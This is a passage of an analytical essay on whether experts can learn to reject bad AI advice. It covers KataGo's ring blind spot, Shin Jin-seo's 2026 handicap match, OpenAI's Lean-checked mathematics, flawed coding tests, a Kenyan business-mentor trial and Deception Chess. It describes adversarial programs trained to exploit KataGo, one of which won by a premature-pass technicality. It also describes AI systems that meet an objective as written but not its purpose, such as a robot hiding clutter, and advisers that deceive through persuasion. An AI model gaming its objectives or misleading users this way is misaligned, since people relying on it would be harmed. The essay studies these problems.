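This seems to contradict the Lichess results, where stronger players made better use of the engine, but the timing of the help may explain the difference. Lichess players asked for analysis after the game, while the pupils could use the button to improve their current position. Strong players would be tempted to do this too, since they also want to win. If this explanation is right, professionals benefit from engines more because of their motivation and the tournament rules against engine help than because of their talent.

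No study has recorded how often professionals look at the engine's move before choosing their own, so it is uncertain how well they meet the condition in private. Professionals also have better coaches and more time than amateurs, and those who fail to keep up may play fewer tournaments and appear less often in the data. Lichess players took 53 days on average to play 50 games against programs, while the studies of Go professionals follow them for years.

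On Lichess, stronger players gained more from each analysed game than weaker players did, whereas among Go professionals the weaker players improved more. One reason may be that the weaker Lichess players were the least likely to look at the games they had lost.

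## Engine errors and the 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

Researchers can get direct evidence that players reject bad advice only from the rare positions where the engine is wrong. They have documented a few types of these positions in both Go and chess, so they can test whether experts notice the errors.

### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a chess position that the stronger side cannot break into, however many extra pieces it has. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes an extreme example, the Penrose position, and variations of it. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, an advantage worth about 29 pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares.

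An engine that searches far ahead finds only positions in which Black is still 29 pawns up, so it tends to score the game as won for Black. To evaluate the position correctly, it would have to detect that neither side can make progress. *Diversifying AI* also mentions a drawn variation that Stockfish scores as a win for White.

A reasonably strong player can prove the draw without an engine, because the bishops can't attack light squares and nothing else can get out. Chess players also know fortresses as a type of position, so they know when to distrust the engine's score. This is selective use in the strict sense, but an easy case because the proof is short.

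### A flaw in KataGo that a program found

KataGo has a blind spot that was much harder to find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo rather than against itself, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

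The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

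Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. In a game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this started at move 74 and took more than 100 moves. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

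David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that the error comes from how the network counts the empty points next to a group, which is in danger when few of them remain. The network seems to count these points by passing information along the group from stone to stone. In a ring, the information keeps circulating, so the network may count the same point several times and rate the group as safe. Rings are very uncommon in normal games, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them by playing itself.

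Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, learned the method from the adversary's game records. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have since beaten several other engines in the same way.

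KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals trained with it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before their program did. Professionals could easily have judged such a ring correctly, since even novices can learn to defend one. But they had no reason to create one, because they used KataGo to study their own games and openings, where rings rarely occur.

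Professionals also had good reason to assume they were wrong when they disagreed with the engine. If a professional strongly disagreed with it in 20 positions and was right in one, trusting the engine would be correct 19 times out of 20, and investigating all 20 would be a lot of work for one discovery. The adversary was rewarded in training only for winning, however odd its moves, so it reached positions that no professional would have thought worth studying.

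The episode therefore suggests that a whole profession can use an engine daily for years without discovering a serious error in positions its players don't normally study. It is only weak evidence that experts can't recognise an engine's errors when they see them.

### Repairing the flaw

In December 2022, Wu spent several hours choosing positions with rings, and about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games against itself then started from them. The original adversary won none of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version with a slightly different ring.

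Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried more thorough repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They let KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo was good at beating the adversaries it had trained against, but a newly trained one won 81 per cent of games against it at a search setting of 512 positions. Training this adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the repaired engine. The researchers also built a Go engine around a different kind of network, and an adversary could still beat it with rings.

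Wu meanwhile continued his own repairs to KataGo. Another new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in a 2026 interview that the obvious attacks no longer work. That may well be true, but a newly trained adversary might still win.

People see only slight differences between the rings in these attacks and find them all about equally easy to defend against. Someone who understands why one ring was in danger can apply the lesson to the next, but KataGo's network seems to have learned from the examples without learning a general rule. An expert who knows about a flaw may therefore be right to stay suspicious after it has been repaired.

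### Errors that players notice themselves

People have found other mistakes without training an adversary. Wang and colleagues list several, mostly from discussions with Wu. Go engines have trouble with ladders, chases across the board that beginners learn early, because the outcome can depend on a single stone dozens of moves away. They have also misplayed the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated joseki in which one side must find unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. Wu corrected KataGo's play by adding a large collection of variations to its training.

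Human analysis also helped with a famous Go problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a version of KataGo that started about 70 per cent of its practice games from positions in this problem. Most of those positions came from lines people had worked out in earlier attempts to solve it, or lines the program preferred.

Morse provides the most direct evidence that a leading professional rejects engine advice. He says that Shin Jin-seo, in commentaries on his world championship games, has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error and given the move he thinks is correct. Morse also says that members of an online computer Go community collect such positions so that KataGo can train on them.

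This is selective use in the strict sense, but nobody seems to have counted how often Shin does it or checked whether he is right. The remaining errors are also small, and no exact solver exists for the positions he comments on.

### Two stones against KataGo

Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul from 17 to 21 July 2026, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He started each game with two black stones on the board, an advantage worth about 18 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (2026), Shin chose the handicap because he thought an even game was hopeless and three stones would make him the favourite.

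At the start, the engine put Shin's chance of winning at 99 per cent. Shin put it at about 10 per cent, Chosun Ilbo reports. Both figures can be right, because the engine's is his chance of winning if he went on to play like an engine. Shin said in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다* (2026) that he had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker settings.

Several reports give Shin's lead more exactly as 18.5 points. In a game of 220 moves, he makes 110, so he can lose an average of about 0.17 points per move to KataGo without falling behind. The table shows how well he stayed within this limit.

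| Game | Length | Result for Shin | Points lost from the initial lead | Loss per move by Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 17 July | 245 moves | resigned when 28.8 points behind | 47.3 | 0.39 |
| 2, 19 July | 290 moves | won by 4.5 points | 14 | 0.10 |
| 3, 21 July | 221 moves | won by 11.5 points | 7 | 0.06 |

In game 1, KataGo's second move approached a black corner from three spaces away, which people rarely do. Shin said afterwards that the move might have lost about one point but had made a month of preparation useless. By Morse's account, he took it as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He played too passively, and then too aggressively to make up for it. Around move 103 he tried to split two of White's groups, and the win rate turned against him for the first time. He resigned with 1 hour and 50 minutes left on his clock.

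If Shin's estimate was right, he had recognised an engine error but did not benefit from it. Punishing the move perfectly would have gained him about a point, but he lost far more than that by playing on in a position he hadn't studied.

### The long joseki and the cut

Game 2 began with a 53-move joseki in the lower right corner, one of the long sequences that became popular with engines. It took about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) identifies it as the Flying Dagger, the joseki that engines used to misplay.

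Reports differ on who chose the sequence. Korea JoongAng Daily writes that KataGo opened with it, while Yangcheng Evening News and International Business Times credit Shin. Both accounts can be partly right. According to International Business Times, KataGo started the sequence by invading the corner at the 3-3 point, and Shin then picked a long variation over a simpler one.

The long joseki variation left KataGo fewer moves in which to catch up, and Shin could play it from memory. By a rough calculation, playing from memory may have saved him about 3 points. Shin made 26 of the variation's 53 moves. If neither side lost any points during it, all 14 points he lost came from his other 119 moves, or about 0.12 points per move. At that rate, he would have lost another 3 points if he had worked out those 26 moves himself, reducing his winning margin to about 1.5 points.

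Morse points out that KataGo has no information about what its opponent has memorised, and that Shin had learned the right answers from KataGo. Human players still make mistakes in this joseki when they play each other, even after years of study. Shin was copying the engine here, but he chose a sequence that he remembered and that suited his lead.

Shin had promised to avoid fights as far as possible. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that in the middle of game 2, at move 102, he nevertheless cut a large white group in two when he could have connected his own stones and waited. Shin said he had resisted many earlier chances to attack and made the cut only after checking that he had enough time to calculate.

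Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리* (2026) and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* highlight move 160 instead, so they may be describing a later cut. Asia Today reports that Shin's lead then grew from 6 points to 8, while his win rate fell to 98 per cent and later to 89.

A fight can increase a player's lead but lower their win rate, because it makes the result less certain. Suppose the final margin is normally distributed around the current lead, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A player who leads by 6 points is 2.4 standard deviations ahead and wins about 99 per cent of the time. If a fight raises the lead to 8 points and the standard deviation to 4, the player is only 2 standard deviations ahead and wins about 98 per cent of the time.

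Shin called the cut the winning move. In his interview with Seoul Shinmun on 28 July, he said that he had played forcefully when he was 7 or 8 points ahead because he could only guess how good his position was, and that he would have played more safely if he had known. The lead he mentions fits move 160 better than move 102. Either way, he won the game partly by taking a risk that he now thinks was unnecessary.

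### Leaving a prepared line

In game 3, KataGo opened on a 3-4 point, as it often had in Shin's practice games. According to Chosun Ilbo, Shin could have replied as he had in game 2 but didn't want to win the same way twice. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* reports that he spent 2 minutes and 25 seconds on his first move and left the line he had studied. Shin said his usual reply had led to similar games with a very high win rate.

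After that he concentrated on territory and avoided large fights. His win rate never fell below 95 per cent according to The Korea Times, or below 99 according to Kyunghyang Shinmun.

Shin's first move shows that he felt free to leave his preparation, but it doesn't show that he had found a mistake in it. He said KataGo probably knew the new path while he didn't, and he was pleased with his position after the opening. The newspaper celebrates the move as a victory of human free will over the engine's answer, but Shin didn't say that answer was wrong.

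### An engine that sets no traps

Shin thinks KataGo's weakness is that it is too perfect, because it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. KataGo calculates its win rates as if its opponent will reply like an engine, and against such replies a trap only makes a lost position worse. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that he had planned to defend and take advantage of KataGo playing only its first-choice move. He felt that this hadn't really worked in game 2 but had in game 3.

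This strategy relies on knowing the assumptions behind the engine's numbers, and doesn't require finding a wrong move. Morse says Shin deliberately gave up small parts of his lead in game 3 to simplify the position. In the calculation above, this corresponds to accepting a smaller lead in exchange for a smaller standard deviation.

KataGo's weakness may depend on its settings. It has a handicap mode, developed through training games between versions with more and less search, in which it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is unlikely to refute. Morse says such features were turned down for the match, and Yangcheng Evening News reports that KataGo was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns. In chess, Leela became much harder to beat at knight odds after its developers trained a network for handicap games, so Shin might also find KataGo much harder to beat in its handicap mode.

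KataGo's settings are not entirely clear. Morse thinks handicap mode was on because KataGo played a strange approach move in game 1 that he considers extremely unlikely without it. Shin thinks 20 seconds per move was enough for KataGo to play its best move every time, so he doesn't attribute his wins to the time limit.

### Ten years of training

The professional Park Jung-sang said that if humans hadn't kept learning over the past ten years, they would have struggled even with three stones. The joseki in game 2 supports his view, since Shin could not have memorised it without engines. Chosun Ilbo also puts today's KataGo about three stones above the AlphaGo of 2016. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo without a handicap, so he would presumably have needed more than three stones against today's KataGo.

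But the measured improvement in professional play is much smaller than Park's remark implies. Morse values a full stone at about 14 points, whereas researchers found a gain of little more than one point in the first 60 moves. Better play later in the game could account for some of the difference, although most studies found less improvement there. Shin spent months studying this opponent, according to The Korea Times, and Morse considers him the strongest player in history by a clear margin. His result is therefore weak evidence of how much the average professional has learned.

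### Calculation and judgement

Morse believes that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games but judged positions less well, the opposite of what most people would expect from a human playing a computer. He says Shin's difficulty was that he could follow two different lines to the end, find himself 7 or 9 points ahead in each, and be unable to tell which was better.

This fits how KataGo works, because its neural network estimates who is winning before the search calculates anything. Shin's uncertainty about his lead in game 2 is an example of the human difficulty that Morse describes.

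Morse's comparison is one commentator's opinion, and other evidence suggests that he overstates his case. International Business Times attributes Shin's defeat in game 1 to a miscalculation in the lower right. KataGo could also reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds.

If he is right, experts should be best at catching the errors they can check by calculating. One such error is failing to see that a ring of stones is about to be captured, which a person can check just by counting its empty points. Small errors of judgement are much harder to catch, and Morse thinks most of KataGo's remaining mistakes are of this kind.

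### Three games

Shin won two of the three games, which is a small sample. If he really had a 10 per cent chance in each game, he would win at least two of them less than 3 per cent of the time, so he was probably too pessimistic. But with a 30 per cent chance per game he would do so 22 per cent of the time, so he could still be a clear underdog with a two-stone handicap. According to Morse, the Chinese engine FineArt beats professionals about 90 per cent of the time in casual games at that handicap, with a minute per move.

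Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and that his victory didn't compare with Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo. He lost only 7 points to KataGo in game 3, less than the 7.5 points that White usually receives in an even game. Morse doesn't believe an even game between them would be close, although he notes that this figure would suggest it. Shin told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he could hardly win an even game by defending and would have to return to his usual fighting style.

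The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year. Morse says Shin may again get two stones next time, but with KataGo's handicap mode switched on and the engine allowed to calculate during his turns.

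## Whether the conditions hold in open-ended work

Go professionals learned from engines that had beaten the best of them, scored any move within seconds and did not try to persuade them. Few other experts have such a tool. A doctor, programmer or shop owner who asks an AI system for advice may not learn until much later, if ever, whether the advice was good. How far the players' experience applies to them depends on which of the same conditions hold in their work.

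### Seven conditions in five cases

The table compares five groups who used chess or Go programs on seven conditions that could have helped them learn.

| Condition | Go professionals since 2017 | Owners of chess computers, 1977–89 | Freestyle chess teams, 2005 | Grandmasters tested on AlphaZero's moves | Lichess players and chess pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results show the machine is stronger | yes | only than weaker players | than most players, but teams beat lone machines | yes | yes |
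| Verdict on each decision within minutes | yes | rough, if any | yes, but engines disagreed | only AlphaZero's solution | yes |
| Freedom to ask "what if" | yes | yes, by playing on | yes, while the clock allowed | no | yes on Lichess |
| One agreed goal | winning | winning | winning | matching AlphaZero's move | winning |
| Study separate from performance | yes | yes | no | yes | yes, except for pupils with the button |
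| Rivals who punish refusal to learn | yes | some | yes | no | few |
| Machine shows lines and doesn't argue | yes | shows only its moves | yes, but teammates argued | yes | yes, with explanations for pupils |

Only the Go professionals met all seven conditions, so we can't tell from their improvement which ones mattered. The other cases offer some clues. When professionals had only AlphaGo's published games, they couldn't check what would have happened after a different move, and their openings barely improved. Chess pupils with a button that revealed the best move improved about half as much as pupils without it. The chess comparison is better evidence because the researchers assigned the button at random.

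Lichess players met nearly all the conditions, yet engine analysis did little for the average player. They may have had too little incentive to improve. An amateur who stops improving can keep playing opponents of the same strength and winning about half the games, whereas a professional who ignores engines loses to colleagues who use them and earns less.

Outside board games, the second condition can seem to be met when an AI system gives a fast estimate but there is no fast way to check it. Choi and colleagues liken the Go player to a radiologist, who can see within seconds an AI system's estimate of how likely a patient is to have a certain disease. A Go player who doubts a win rate can play the position out against the engine that evening, but a radiologist who doubts the estimate has to wait for further tests, and may never hear what happened to a patient who went home without any.

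### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check work more reliably than players can with an engine. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the previous ones. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, whereas an engine's win rate is only an estimate, and KataGo's was badly wrong about rings of stones. A mathematician can rely on an accepted proof without knowing the record of the person or program that wrote it, so the first condition in the table hardly matters.

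OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without this check. In February 2026 it released its attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In August it published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, helped to formalise the proofs in Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness.

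The release of 6 October was far larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that makes about 156 with a Lean version and 216 without.

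A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean is good at catching sign errors because they usually make a later step invalid.

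Readers of the unchecked manuscripts have to decide how much to trust them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, deleting all the manuscripts would mean throwing out mostly usable results. But reading them all is hardly possible, and even the summaries fill about 40 pages.

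Mathematicians also can't use Lean to decide which results deserve their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant and found only one that had passed the formal check, according to Infobae.

### What Lean leaves open

Lean checks the statement written in its language, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.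 The error is therefore probably harmless, but mathematicians trying to understand the verified proof were studying the wrong text.

A valid proof can also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of OpenAI's results combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the step creative but elementary. Lean can't detect a lack of originality because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

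A bigger difference from Go, for learning, is that Lean can't estimate which of two unfinished approaches is more likely to succeed. It can only check the steps already taken, whereas an engine can compare two plans in the middle of a game. Choosing an approach may be the most important decision in a research project, and the mathematician gets no feedback on that choice until one of the approaches works. If neither works, both may have been bad, or the mathematician may have given up on the right one too early.

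Lean does let mathematicians ask some "what if" questions. For example, they can drop an assumption from a theorem and see which step of the proof fails. The failure shows that this proof needs the assumption, but the theorem may still be true without it.

An AI system that solves research problems could answer more of these questions, but OpenAI has not released the model. Mathematicians are therefore roughly where Go professionals were in 2016, when they had AlphaGo's games but couldn't run AlphaGo. Mathematicians do have one advantage, because a proof, unlike a game record, includes reasons. But the reasons help only if people can follow them, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

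Outsiders can't judge the model's record either. In chess and Go, everyone sees the engine's losses as well as its wins. When OpenAI announced that its ten results in August had cost less than $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In October OpenAI did give a total of about 4,000 problems, but it published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. So dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. He also says that until others can run the model, people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem at the first attempt as unverified, according to Engadget's *OpenAI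 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Unlike Go and chess players, mathematicians also disagree about the goal. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can stop once Lean accepts the proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that others value the techniques and further questions that come from working on a hard problem. For them, an unreadable proof leaves most of the work undone.

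### Tests that reject correct programs

Programmers can check code by running tests, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. The results often arrive within seconds and show which test failed. Programmers can then change a line and run the tests again, so they have nearly the same freedom to experiment as a Go player with an engine. But somebody has to write the tests, and the tests may be wrong.

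SWE-bench Verified, a widely used measure of AI coding ability, shows how often this can happen. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and an AI system solves a problem if its code changes pass a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they may have passed some tests from memory.

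OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because a wrong program that passes counts as a success. The audit therefore doesn't show how many wrong programs passed.

Flawed tests also become more misleading as the programs they check improve. Suppose the tests reject one correct program in eight and accept one wrong program in ten. The table shows the results for 100 programs from a mediocre AI assistant and 100 from a good one.

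| | Mediocre assistant | Good assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 80 | 96 |
| Correct programs that fail | 10 | 12 |
| Wrong programs that fail | 18 | 3.6 |
| Share of failures that are the test's fault | 36% | 77% |

A programmer who blames the code for every failed test is usually right if a mediocre assistant wrote it, but usually wrong if a good one did, even with the same tests. A player who checked a strong engine's moves with a weaker engine would have the same problem.

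Programmers do have one advantage over Go players, because they can read a test to see why their code failed, while a player can't tell from a win rate why a move is bad. Programmers can therefore learn when to distrust a test, as chess players have learned to distrust an engine's score in a fortress.

A test can also be correct but too narrow. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many of them by meeting an objective as written but not its purpose. Its hypothetical example is a cleaning robot that developers reward for reducing visible clutter, and which might learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards. A program can similarly pass its tests while neglecting what nobody thought to check. This can't happen in Go, because the rules define winning completely.

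### Advice to Kenyan business owners

Business owners learn much less from the result of any single decision. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice in a five-month trial with 640 business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners access to a GPT-4-based mentor on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide.

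On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue or profits. But owners whose businesses did well before the trial gained about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses did badly lost about 8 per cent. The researchers compared each group with similar owners who had only the guide, so the fact that a better year often follows a bad one can't explain the pattern.

The opposite happened among Go professionals, where the weaker players improved more. Both groups of owners asked for advice, but an exploratory analysis of their messages suggested that the less successful ones asked about harder problems. They may also have been worse at recognising which suggestions suited their business. A weaker Go player who misunderstands an engine's move sees the win rate fall as soon as he follows it up badly, whereas a shop owner who follows unsuitable advice may notice a slow month without learning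 whether the advice caused it.

A business also gives an owner too little information to work out later what went wrong. Suppose monthly profit varies with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of its average, and a piece of advice raises the average by 10 per cent. An owner compares *n* months before the change with *n* months after it:

standard error of the difference = 40 × √(2 ÷ *n*) percentage points.

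For a gain of 10 points to be twice the standard error, *n* has to be 128. The owner would need more than ten years of records from before the change and as many from after it, with nothing else changing. Researchers can detect an effect sooner by averaging over hundreds of businesses, but they learn whether the mentor helped the group, not whether one owner was right to follow one suggestion.

The mentor also has only what the owner types to go on, whereas a Go engine and its user both have the complete position. An owner can therefore reject advice for a good reason that the mentor could not have foreseen. An outsider reading the messages lacks the same context, and so can't easily tell whether the owner is using the advice selectively or discounting all of it.

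### Choosing among advisers who may lie

Players trust engines partly because engines are not designed to mislead them. In 2023, members of an internet forum tried out Deception Chess, a form of chess in which some advisers have a reason to mislead the player. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three people who are better than both. One adviser wants the player to win, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. The player knows that some of the advice is dishonest but not whose, and nobody may consult an engine.

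The organiser wanted to know whether people could use AI safety advice from AI systems that might be lying, but he organised only two games.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | about 800 to 900 | beginner |
| Opponent | program, about 1200 to 1300 | program, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | about 1500 to 1600 | about 1900 |
| Time used | 2.5 hours | just over 2 hours |
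| Result for the player | won | lost |

(The numbers are estimated ratings.)

The rating formula gives the player in the first game an expected score of about 0.09 without advice, and an adviser playing alone about 0.85. He therefore seems to have benefited from the discussion, even though most of the advisers wanted him to lose. The organiser saw this as a hopeful sign that people could find the truth among dishonest advisers.

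However, the player hadn't worked out who was lying, and at the end he was 70 per cent sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser. For the first half of the game the liars had mostly suggested good moves to gain his trust, so following them did him little harm. One of them talked him out of a queen move that the honest adviser had wrongly recommended. The opponent also made several mistakes, including giving up a pawn for nothing.

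Suspicion made the player reject good advice. Late in the game, the honest adviser suggested pushing a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. The move involved a sacrifice, so everyone distrusted it, and the player chose something else. The honest adviser wondered afterwards whether he should have held back correct moves that looked suspicious. Lie detection in this game was poor for both honest and deceptive advice, but the player still won.

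Move 22 decided the second game. A liar suggested taking a rook with a knight, and the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. The player was running out of time and took the rook, and White captured his queen on the next move. After the game he said he was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, though it isn't clear when he had realised it. He had also misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar.

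Even a very weak engine would have shown that the queen was about to be captured. The honest adviser knew more than such an engine but could only make assertions, and the liars could contradict them just as confidently. Because the player was a beginner, the advisers could rarely discuss more than the next move or two with him, so they fell back on general principles, which a liar can invoke as easily as an honest person.

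Two games with different people can't show that a larger gap in skill makes deception easier. The beginner also misread chess notation several times and might have lost even if all the advisers had been honest. One reader replied that such confusion belongs in the experiment, because people who get advice on a difficult subject are often confused about the basics. A proper test would need many games, including some where the same players had no advisers and some where all their advisers were honest.

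### Advisers that argue

Engines leave players to work out the reasons for a move, whereas a chatbot gives reasons immediately. These reasons may save users a lot of work, but they can also persuade them to accept a bad suggestion, because a fluent argument can be wrong.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study measured influence, not the quality of advice. Deciding whether to donate has no correct answer comparable to the best move in a Go or chess position.

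Persuasion can make people follow more advice without making them more selective. Suppose an adviser makes 100 suggestions, 70 of them good, and a listener follows half of the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones, or 35 good and 6 bad. If the adviser becomes more persuasive and the listener follows 80 per cent of both kinds, the numbers rise to 56 and 24. The listener now follows more good advice but no longer distinguishes it from bad. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the 18 extra mistakes do.

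Go players can also defer too much to an engine, as their choice of corner sequences suggests. But a suspicious player can try a different sequence against the engine, whereas someone who doubts a chatbot and asks for more evidence gets more text from the same chatbot.

Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. A single model argues for an answer, and a person who knows less asks it questions. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Human consultants often misled the judge by obscuring the relevant evidence. An engine can't easily do this in Go or chess, because all the evidence is on the board.

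The consultants in these experiments had to deliberately defend the wrong answer half the time, presumably far more often than an ordinary assistant gives one. The experiments therefore show how well people resist deliberate deception, not how often chatbots mislead their users. Debate also needs an opponent who exposes false claims. In the second game of Deception Chess, the honest adviser exposed one, but the player had no time to check who was right.

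Such deception is hard to study in open-ended work because someone has to know the right answers to score the results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) favoured tests of deception with clear correct answers and easily verifiable outputs. In one test, people answer factual questions, talk to an assistant that is either honest or promoting wrong answers, and then answer again. This is a good way to measure whether people follow good advice more than bad. But people can often check a factual claim against other things they know, and they may do worse when a chatbot recommends a business plan.

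### Dividing the work into checkable parts

When a whole project is too hard to judge, experts may still be able to judge its parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes iterated amplification, a method of training AI systems that builds the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones. Experts could use the same idea to create some of the conditions that Go players have. A researcher might ask an AI system for a calculation, a program and a literature search separately, and check each one before using it.

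Suppose a project has 20 parts, the AI system gets each part right 95 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole. Without checking, the project succeeds 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of the time. If a checker finds and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, each part is right 99.5 per cent of the time and the project succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If three of the parts can't be checked, the figure is

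0.995¹⁷ × 0.95³ = 0.79.

Checking 17 of the 20 parts more than doubles the chance of success, but the three unchecked parts cause about two thirds of the remaining failures.

This calculation is probably too favourable, because it treats the unchecked parts of the work as no harder or more important than the rest. The unchecked parts may include choosing the problem, deciding what would count as a solution, and fitting the parts together. In mathematics, Lean can check every step of a proof, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Checking may also draw effort away from these parts, because an AI system trained or rewarded only for what developers can check will improve mainly at that.

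Mistakes in different parts aren't independent either. The sign error in OpenAI's release invalidated three manuscripts. Two of them might have looked sound to someone who checked them separately and assumed the shared construction was correct. If ten parts rely on the same wrong assumption, checking each one against that assumption won't reveal the error.

Evaluating work in parts is unusually effective in Go because an engine's evaluation of one move is already an estimate for the whole game. If the estimates are accurate and a player loses no win rate on any move, nothing else can worsen the player's result. A software test or a checked calculation covers only one part of a project, so someone still has to judge the project as a whole.

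Dharna and colleagues argue that AI systems' unexpected solutions can speed up science if researchers combine well-defined objectives and rigorous checks with their own judgement. Combining checks with judgement seems a better aim than making every part of the work checkable. Checks can free an expert's time for the remaining decisions, much as memorised corner sequences leave a Go player more time for the middle game. But Go professionals improved least in the middle game, even though they had an engine to score every move, and an expert may have to make the unchecked decisions without such help.
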